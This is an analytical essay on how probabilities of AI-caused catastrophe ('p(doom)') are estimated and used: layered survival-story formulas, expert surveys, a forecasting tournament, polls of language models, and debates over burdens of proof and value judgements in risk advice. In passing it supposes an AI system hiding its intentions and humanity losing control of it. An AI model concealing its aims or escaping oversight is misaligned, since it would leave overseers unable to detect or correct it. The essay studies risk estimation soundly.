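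$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\neg T) \times P(\neg C \mid \neg T) \times P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C) \times P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

Each factor is the chance that a layer fails if all the earlier ones have failed. The opinions of several imaginary people are then tried out.

| Chance that the layer works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
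|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The pessimist's total is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each of four steps. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the method leaves a wide range of uncertainty, but they think it rules out the strong optimist's estimate. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. Cappelen and colleagues find such confidence hard to justify, partly because they are looking ahead a few thousand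 years. Even a 1% risk in each century would add up to about 39% over fifty centuries.

That long period also makes their figures hard to compare with others, as does their choice of outcomes. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not a world in which AI merely holds political control. Ord counted losing control of the future as a catastrophe, and gave his 10% for a single century. The moderate optimist's 6.25% therefore covers fewer outcomes than Ord's figure, over a far longer time.

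Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but thinks people will put the wrong numbers into it, because the layers depend on one another. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI system may be to use other AI systems, which must themselves be aligned. Suppose half of the hope for oversight rests on such methods. If alignment has failed, they will fail too, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's total then rises by half, from 6.25% to about 9.4%, though Grossi puts the increase at a third. If the hope for oversight is spread equally over methods that need aligned AI, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, the total rises to 10.4%.

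This is more a warning about using the formula than a fault in it. The last factor is already the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so a careful person would have left out any method that needs aligned AI. The size of the correction also depends on Grossi's decision to divide the 50% equally between kinds of oversight, which rests on a principle he admits is controversial. But people probably do forget such connections when they write down four numbers in a row, which would make their totals too low.

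Grossi's point about unknown survival stories is harder to answer. Cappelen and colleagues suggest one could add a fifth layer for "other survival stories". If the moderate optimist gives it a 50% chance, the total is halved to about 3.1%. If it later turns out to contain four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the total falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, so there is no reason to prefer one of these figures to another. The layers can also affect one another over time, which the formula doesn't show. If people restrict AI research after an accident and the restrictions eventually fail, they might face powerful AI with outdated methods of control and be in more danger than if they had never restricted it.

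According to the philosopher Leonard Dung, a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk because it is likely to be incomplete. He thinks the list neglects, for example, a world in which many powerful AI systems, none of them aligned, prevent each other from taking over. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it covers only some of the ways in which things could go wrong. Researchers could use both methods and look at the range in between. They could also test the estimates without waiting for a catastrophe, because a lower bound above the upper one would mean that at least one estimate was wrong.

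In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A list of reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, will be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that was not on it. The comparison seems to support Dung more than them. People can list the reasons for missing a party because they have seen many guests miss parties, but nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

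Other chains of probabilities have the same weakness. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) bases its analysis of growth and risk on a p(doom) built from four probabilities, and describes the values it uses as "rough numerical guesses" loosely based on what experts have said. Splitting one guess into four helps readers see where they disagree, as with Ord's two factors, but it adds no evidence about any of the four.

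### Asking groups of experts

When the evidence is this thin, researchers often ask many people for estimates and take the median or mean. If each person has some information, their mistakes may partly cancel out. This works only if people judge independently. Beard and colleagues point out that participants have often filled in surveys at conferences, where they can influence one another, and that members of a small research community tend to have similar biases.

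Combining the answers can also give odd results. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first says 50% and 1%, the second 90% and 40%, and the third 5% and 80%. The median answers are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 0.5%, 36% and 4%, and the median of those is 4%. A journalist could report either figure as what the experts think.

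Structured elicitation tries to improve the judgements before anyone combines them. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and at first they tended to reject the idea altogether, which is what a simple survey would have recorded. He then asked them what made such a disease impossible and what properties it would need. They gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well, though one still thought that public health measures would always be enough. None would let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

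Another option is to give more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. This has worked in several fields, but for existential risk there are no past cases to test people on. Beard and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to tell whether someone who is good at predicting next year's AI can also predict the distant future.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

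The most ambitious attempt to get a reliable figure was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's own report, puts the number of participants at 169. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly over short periods. They argued with one another, worked in teams and could win money for good forecasts and for persuading others.

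Nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring on the long-range questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It is meant to give people who expect others to work hard at finding the truth a reason to do the same.

The AI experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, points out that the two groups should have been able to converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, but did not. Few people changed their minds after months of discussion.

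The organisers then tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. Many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

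Track records so far don't show whether the superforecasters' lower figure or the experts' higher one is more reliable. Superforecasters have better records than many experts on political questions, but Beard and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks a good deal when they forecast more than a year ahead, and 2100 was 78 years away. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, and the two groups had done about equally well. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports no correlation between how accurate people had been on these questions and how much existential risk they expected.

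### One person's judgement

The method people use most freely is to think about the question and name a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to align and how well people will govern it. Such estimates need not be worthless, since according to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly reliably. But few people who have published estimates report having had such training or say how uncertain they are.

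People estimating existential risk also need a starting probability, and some philosophers take theirs from the doomsday argument. They assume that we are unlikely to be living near the very beginning of human history, and infer from its length so far how much is probably left. One version gives a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, and another gives 20% for the next century alone. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low for rigour. There may be so little evidence about existential risk that the final estimate stays close to the starting one, whereas in most sciences evidence would soon correct a poor starting point.

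### Asking language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

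The researchers could not settle the question, and the models' answers do not settle it either. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which overlap heavily and probably include the published surveys. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appear in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk says that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers train the models to behave. Similarly, someone who reads the same agency report in 241 newspapers has no more evidence than someone who reads it in one.

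Some results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model's figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same estimates but allowed for a higher maximum. Kauk mentions that capable models may have some knowledge of what they can do, but stresses that the data do not show this. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely, which could simply mean that their training data had become more alike. One could test whether models are copying by training one without any published estimates and then asking it the question.

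The question also specifies no time period. An answer of 10% could refer to the next ten years or the next ten thousand, so even if it were well founded, it would not be a risk estimate in the usual sense.

### The case against using any of these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of existential risk from AI. They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none of them works for this risk.

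One way to produce a probability is to reason from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters always have some choice about which class to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree. No country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster estimating the chance of it could look at failed negotiations or at withdrawals from other treaties. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

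Researchers can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids. No theory of technology and politics is good enough for that. Some researchers assume that an AI system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption has much weaker support than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

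The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement, which others could trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record justifies trust only on similar questions. If someone who had correctly predicted every recent election announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that people gave in the tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

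They suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictive policies have to justify their figures.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's explanations for high figures is less convincing. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3%, 0.03% or 0.0003%. The scoring rules that forecasters use reward reporting the mean, which is about 1%, although the middle value is more than thirty times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an upward bias. Bates makes a related complaint in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculates a risk of about 1.6% from a chain of uncertain probabilities and warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs range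 over several orders of magnitude. But anyone who had to bet on the event should use the mean, because a one in three chance of a 3% risk is already a 1% risk. Nearly all of the 1% comes from the possibility that the highest value is right, which readers can't tell from the single figure.

### How many forecasts it takes to catch an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. They imagine two people who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than some floor $\varepsilon$, say 1%, even when the true probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

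The log score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The cautious forecaster loses points only on events less likely than the floor, and few on each of those, so the average loss over all events is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Luck makes scores vary a great deal from event to event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ forecasts, or a hundred million, before the accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, they get $1/\varepsilon^6$, or a trillion.

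However, their two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from events on which they would have agreed. If both answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical 99% of the time and on those questions the luck cancels out exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but the algebra is short. For an event with a true probability $p$ below the floor, the accurate forecaster's expected lead in log score is approximately

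$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon - p$$

Averaged over all events, the lead is $\varepsilon^2/4$. The variance of the difference between the two scores also comes to about $\varepsilon^2/4$, so its standard deviation is $\varepsilon/2$. For a 95% chance of being ahead after $N$ questions, the average lead has to be 1.645 times the standard error:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} = 1.645 \times \frac{\varepsilon/2}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{11}{\varepsilon^2}$$

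With a floor of 1%, that is about 110,000 questions. This estimate is slightly too low because it uses a normal approximation, while only a handful of the rare events happen and each one greatly worsens the accurate forecaster's score. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about $14/\varepsilon^2$, or 140,000. The normal approximation for the Brier score gives about $8/\varepsilon^2$. So for the log score Narayanan and Kapoor's number is about 700 times too high if the forecasters can answer the same questions, and for the Brier score the gap is in the millions.

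Even 140,000 overstates the number of questions needed, because the two forecasters disagree on only about 1,400 of them. An organiser who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% could leave out the rest. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%.

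Testing can show who exaggerates rare risks if there are enough rare events of the right kind, but for human extinction there are not. A person could be perfectly calibrated on 1,400 rare floods, coups and bank failures and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a hundred. The argument about reference classes is the important one, and the statistical argument adds little to it.

### What people can check instead

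Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has defended giving probabilities to unique events against people who think it wrong in principle. People who predict many such events can be well calibrated, as weather forecasters can. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander, but they object on empirical grounds to using probabilities of AI extinction in policy. They think these particular forecasts are unreliable, though they allow that this could change.

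*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more practical reply, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and they cannot wait for better ones when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. This is a good argument against ignoring a danger just because nobody can measure it, but a weaker argument for any particular number. The engineers also knew of damaged seals on earlier flights, and nobody has comparable evidence for an AI takeover.

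Another response is to make forecasts that can be checked against events. The *Automatic AI Risks Outlook* (2026) does this for smaller, observable harms from AI. Beard and colleagues had suggested a similar approach to other hazards, such as betting markets on whether a large asteroid will pass closer than the Moon or whether a terrorist group will set off a nuclear weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the questions are precise enough to settle. Such forecasts can show who understands how AI is developing and which harms are becoming more common. How much they reveal about extinction depends on whether small accidents and total catastrophes have the same causes, which they might not. People can learn from an accident and prevent the next one, whereas a system that was hiding its intentions might cause no small accidents to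 learn from.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could already score some forecasts of AI progress, including forecasts of benchmark results. The superforecasters and experts in its tournament were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In 2022, for instance, both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July 2025.

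These results weaken the case of anyone who gave a low risk because powerful AI seemed far away. They bear on extinction only indirectly, because powerful AI is only one of the conditions for it. If Ord raised his chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century from 50% to 100%, his estimate of the risk from AI would double to 20%. That estimate would still depend on his much less certain guess about whether humanity then loses control, and results in mathematics are hardly evidence about that. Faster progress could leave less time to make AI safe, or it could give safety researchers much better tools. The superforecasters' 0.38% deserves less trust than it did in 2022, but their mistakes about the speed of progress do not show whether they should have said 1% or 30%.

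## Whether reporting a probability keeps a scientist clear of value judgements

People who give a p(doom) often add that it is only their credence, the philosopher's term for subjective probability. They say how likely they think a catastrophe is and leave others to decide what to do about it. If the estimate can be separated from the decision in this way, even a poorly supported one contains no moral opinions, apart from any in its definition of catastrophe. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid value judgements this way.

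### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic statement of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Earlier critics of value-free science had pointed out that scientists choose their topics for moral or personal reasons and have feelings like anyone else. Rudner thought this was too weak. A defender could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science, and that a perfect scientist would keep feelings out of it. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgements, and argued as follows:

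1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

People want much better evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also considered an existential risk. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bomb, accepted that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how probable they had needed this to be, why they had thought that probability high enough, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in this form.

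Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgements, but he denied that accepting hypotheses is their job. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would serve them both. The strictest standard that anyone might need would be wrong for everybody else. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each decide. His argument applies even to Rudner's belt buckles, because a faulty buckle is embarrassing in a classroom but could be fatal on a mountain, as Winsberg (2024) points out in *Managing Values in Science*.

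Jeffrey's reply is that scientists only state their credences, and it suits existential risk rather well. A student choosing a career, a foundation awarding research grants and a government considering a moratorium might all consult the same estimate of the risk from AI, but no single verdict that AI is or isn't dangerous could serve all three.

### Believing a probability and announcing one

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is $p$. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then so does determining a probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence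 determines probabilities. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make this a matter of pure logic. Jeffrey noted that one would still have to choose among Carnap's possible formulas, and that Carnap himself called this choice a practical decision.

Rudner's rejoinder seems weak as a claim about belief. A skater can be 20% confident that the ice is too thin without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. If they had to accept one, they would need to be confident enough of it, which would mean accepting another hypothesis about that confidence, and so on without end. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) describes a similar regress for the idea that people should always weigh the good and bad consequences of forming a belief. Someone who glanced at a lamp to see whether it was on would have to weigh the consequences of being wrong, then the consequences of being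 wrong about those consequences, and would never finish.

The rejoinder is much stronger as a claim about what scientists tell other people. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but she revives his conclusion by completing the rejoinder with a distinction between private and public decisions. Telling a government that the probability of something is 10% is certainly a decision, and it has consequences, even if being 10% confident of it is not a decision.

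Steele also broadens Rudner's assumption about the form of scientific advice. Advisers may not have to say yes or no, but they must convert their beliefs into categories they can report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two sets of categories, which Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, describes as qualitative judgements of confidence and quantitative but usually imprecise likelihoods. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. A scientist whose opinion wavers between 85% and 95% has to choose between the two terms. Choosing "very likely" might lead to an expensive response that the evidence doesn't support, while choosing "likely" might leave people unprepared.

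Ord's conversion was much harder, because he needed a single figure for AI in his table and thought one of the two factors behind it could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The evidence didn't determine the 20% he settled on for that factor. This doesn't show that his values did, but anyone choosing from such a wide range can foresee how people will react to the result. Martin Hellman openly let concern about people's reactions affect his estimate for nuclear war.

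The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument around 2000. One of her main examples is whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. If scientists wrongly say they do, regulators may shut down useful businesses, while the opposite mistake leaves the public exposed to a poison. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* opposes the ideal that science should be free of values, and *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues that a different ideal, which depends on separating two roles for values, can protect the integrity of science. Values play a direct role when somebody believes a claim because the world would be better if it were true, and Douglas rules this out when scientists are deciding what to believe. Values play an indirect role when they help to settle how much evidence is enough, which she thinks is unavoidable.

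Magnus argues that these are different values, not the same values in two roles. Having cancer would be bad, but that is no reason to believe that one does or doesn't have it. It can matter, though, how bad it would be to believe wrongly that one is healthy, compared with believing wrongly that one is ill. Similarly, the horror of human extinction is no evidence about how likely it is, but the harm from ignoring a real danger may be a good reason to demand strong evidence before ignoring it.

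### Hedged claims

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, concedes that Rudner would be right if scientists had to give plain answers to uncertain questions. But he thinks they can weaken their claims instead. They can report a range, say that something is possible or that nobody has ruled it out, or state a result that depends on an explicit assumption.

Douglas had already objected that this only moves the value judgement to the description of uncertainty. Scientists have to decide whether that description is accurate enough, which depends on how much harm an inaccurate one could do. Betz replies that they can go on hedging until the remaining doubt makes no practical difference. Someone could in principle be wrong that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic, but no policymaker needs to worry about that possibility. A sufficiently cautious statement about an uncertain subject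 can be as secure as those claims. Betz's example is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. These range from knowing enough to give a full probability distribution to hardly understanding the process, in which case the guidance lets scientists say so without offering any number.

Unlike Jeffrey's scientist, who always supplies a probability, Betz's may refuse to give one. On AI, an adviser who followed Betz might say, "Nobody has shown that people would keep control of superhuman AI, and nobody can give a reliable probability that they would lose it." That seems about as certain as a statement on the subject can be, and it contains no moral judgement. Most people who give a p(doom) and most of their critics could agree with it.

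However, a minister who heard only this could not tell whether AI deserved more attention than any other danger that nobody has ruled out. Betz thinks such statements are still useful, for instance to people who want to prepare for the worst case. He also mentions the objection that policymakers might ignore very cautious advice, and replies that its supporters give no detailed evidence for it. Even so, choosing between a safe but vague statement and a useful but doubtful one means weighing the harm of misleading people against the harm of leaving them uninformed.

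*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable provided that the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and that scientists and decision-makers are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. The chapter concludes that the ideal does not suit climate science. The ideal suits estimates of existential risk even less, given the huge disagreement over laboratory accidents and the newspapers' misreading of Ord's one in six.

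### Values inside a model

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argue that moral and social values can influence a probability before anyone decides whether to report it. Their case is climate modelling. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* reconstructs Winsberg's later version of the argument. Climate scientists often derive probabilities from the spread of results that different models produce. Those results depend on decades of choices about which physical processes to include, in which order and with what simplifications. Often the evidence didn't favour one option, and the choice depended on social values. For example, modellers have worked harder on surface temperature and droughts than on the average height of a given pressure level in the atmosphere, because people care more about temperature and droughts. Scientists can't now work out how each choice affected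 the final probability, so they can't correct for it.

Parker accepts much of this but thinks it exaggerates the influence of social values. A team may add a process to its model simply because it already has the computer code, or because its members are experts on that process. Majszak (2025) adds that climate scientists also use intuition and tacit knowledge to deal with uncertainty, and that these are subjective in the same way as value judgements. A probability can therefore depend heavily on who produced it without reflecting anyone's moral values.

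The argument from climate models doesn't transfer easily to AI, because hardly any estimate of existential risk from AI comes from a model of that kind. But the people who produce the estimates still rely on some choices that others made. Magnus gives the example of a student who applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance without knowing what trade-off it makes between false alarms and missed discoveries. The trade-off reflects the values of whoever set the convention, not the student's. Similarly, a researcher who answers a survey about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" adopts somebody else's view of which outcomes belong together.

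Winsberg has since made a more general argument that does apply to p(doom). If you ask an expert whether you have time to cross a road before an approaching truck arrives, a yes or no depends both on when the truck will arrive and on how much worse it would be to be hit than to wait. Winsberg thinks beliefs and values are different things, but people can hardly ever separate them in practice. They usually just decide, and it can take long questioning to discover which combination of the two led to the decision.

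Jeffrey's reply works well for the truck, since the expert could say that it will arrive in about six seconds. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% has no comparable measurement to rely on. Even after years of thinking about the subject, they may be unable to tell how much of the figure comes from evidence and how much from dread, or from wanting other people to take the problem seriously.

### The decision threshold

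In *Inductive risk*, Dressel responds to Rudner's claim about the perfect scientist by describing one who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares about the advancement of science above everything else. In each choice of method, this scientist weights benefits to science by $T$ and all other benefits by $1-T$. Nothing prevents the scientist from setting $T$ to 1 and ignoring everything outside science, so Dressel concludes that value judgements of the kind Rudner had in mind are avoidable in principle.

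He thinks the perfect scientist should sometimes make value judgements anyway. If two methods are equally good for science and one would do more good in the world, it would be wrong to choose by rolling a die. Exact ties are rare, but they become more common when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 40%. Ties should be very common on AI, where the ranges are far wider.

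Dressel also works out how strong the evidence must be before the scientist acts on it. A simple version of his formula applies to anyone facing a possible danger. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $c_1$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_2$ the cost of a missed danger. Someone who acts pays $c_1$ if there was no danger, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)c_1$. Someone who does nothing pays $c_2$ if the danger was real, so the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,c_2$. Acting is better when

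$$p\,c_2 > (1-p)\,c_1, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

The cost of a false alarm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when there is no danger. The cost of a missed danger, $c_2$, is how much worse doing nothing is than acting when the danger is real. If acting would prevent only a tenth of the harm, then $c_2$ is at most a tenth of the harm.

Jeffrey's example was a skater who thinks there is a 20% chance that the ice is too thin. If a soaking is just as bad as missing an afternoon's skating, the skater should go ahead, because the risk is below the threshold of 50%. If a soaking is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the skater should stay on the bank.

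For AI, one can compare two cost ratios with the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| A missed danger is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Threshold | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 999 | 0.1% | Act | Act |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but this difference changes the decision only if a missed danger is between about 32 and 262 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range, both estimates lead to the same decision, and which decision that is depends on a judgement neither group was asked to make about how bad each error would be.

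The formula also shows what can go wrong if forecasters, trying to be responsible, adjust their probabilities to allow for the harm that errors would do. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 0.5% but reports 2%, because missing a catastrophe would be much worse than raising a false alarm. A minister who thinks it would be 99 times worse has a threshold of 1%, and so acts. If the forecaster had reported 0.5%, the same minister, with the same values, would not have acted. The harm of a missed catastrophe has counted twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold. Douglas's indirect role therefore suits a yes-or-no verdict much better than a probability that somebody else will use to decide. This is a good reason to keep to Jeffrey's division of labour as far as possible, even if nobody can follow it perfectly.

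### Two opposed burdens of proof

When the evidence is poor, people often argue about who has to prove their case. The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden on those who dismiss existential risk from AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present harms. His title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Eight billion people could die if the danger is wrongly dismissed, so Price thinks anyone who dismisses it needs to be extremely sure. He doubts that the editors could have had the expertise to be that sure, especially as some leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

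Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictive policies, who must justify their figures and deal with reasons to think they are too high. Besides arguing that the estimates are unreliable, they argue that a government has to be able to justify its use of power to the public. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the sacrifice is large and falls on some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to use and modify, which would require particular people and companies to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger. They do not object to forecasts as academic work, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

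Price quotes Douglas's description of two attitudes to error. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid sending a real one home, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price would treat AI risk the way the emergency room treats possible heart patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is closer to the court's.

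Price's position needs both the premise that a missed catastrophe would be enormously worse than a false alarm and the premise that doing nothing is a choice like any other, which people have to defend by its likely results. Narayanan and Kapoor's legitimacy argument needs a different kind of premise, that state coercion requires a special justification, which failing to prevent a harm does not. Someone could accept this premise and still think that a false alarm would do little harm. The premise limits which values of $p$ a government may use at all, without raising $c_1$ in the formula. Two people could therefore agree on the probability and on how bad each error would be, and still disagree about whether the government may act.

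Someone who fears AI could use the legitimacy argument against its developers, who expose everyone to a possible danger because of their own controversial belief that it is small or manageable. Reasonable people can reject that belief too. Liberal states restrict people who endanger others, for instance by banning drunk driving. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those laws are based on accident records which nobody can reasonably dismiss. That answer is consistent, but it means a government could not restrict a new technology until the evidence against it was strong, which might be too late for an extinction risk. They acknowledge this timing problem at the start of their essay.

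They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it.

The usual objection to Price is that his rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. He does set a very low limit on risk. He notes that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, and looks for a much safer standard. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids and comets is above that limit. The comparison with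 flying is also loose, because people accept the risk of a flight in return for getting somewhere, and the accident rate doesn't measure what they would give up to reduce it.

Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two answers. One is that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. This helps to exclude cranks, but it lets the people who are most worried judge whether their own worry deserves attention. His other answer is that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is true even of sceptics. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times his limit. But the answer relies on the very estimates whose reliability is in dispute, and it leaves the rule without any protection against the next imagined disaster. (Tiny probabilities of vast losses raise a further problem, which belongs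 with the question of how to set priorities.)

He could give a better answer. The threshold depends on the harm from a false alarm as well as the harm from a missed danger, so it differs between responses. Reading the arguments or funding research takes few resources, and a very small probability can justify it. A moratorium on AI would mean giving up far more, so it needs a much higher probability. A moratorium might also carry its own risk of catastrophe, for example if it left humanity without a technology that could have stopped a pandemic. In that case the low threshold applies to the danger from a moratorium as well as the danger from AI, and the slogan doesn't settle which to choose. Jeffrey made the same point about the child and the monkey. Most of what Price asks for is serious attention and the institutions to provide it, which Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept, but they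 disagree with him about restrictions.

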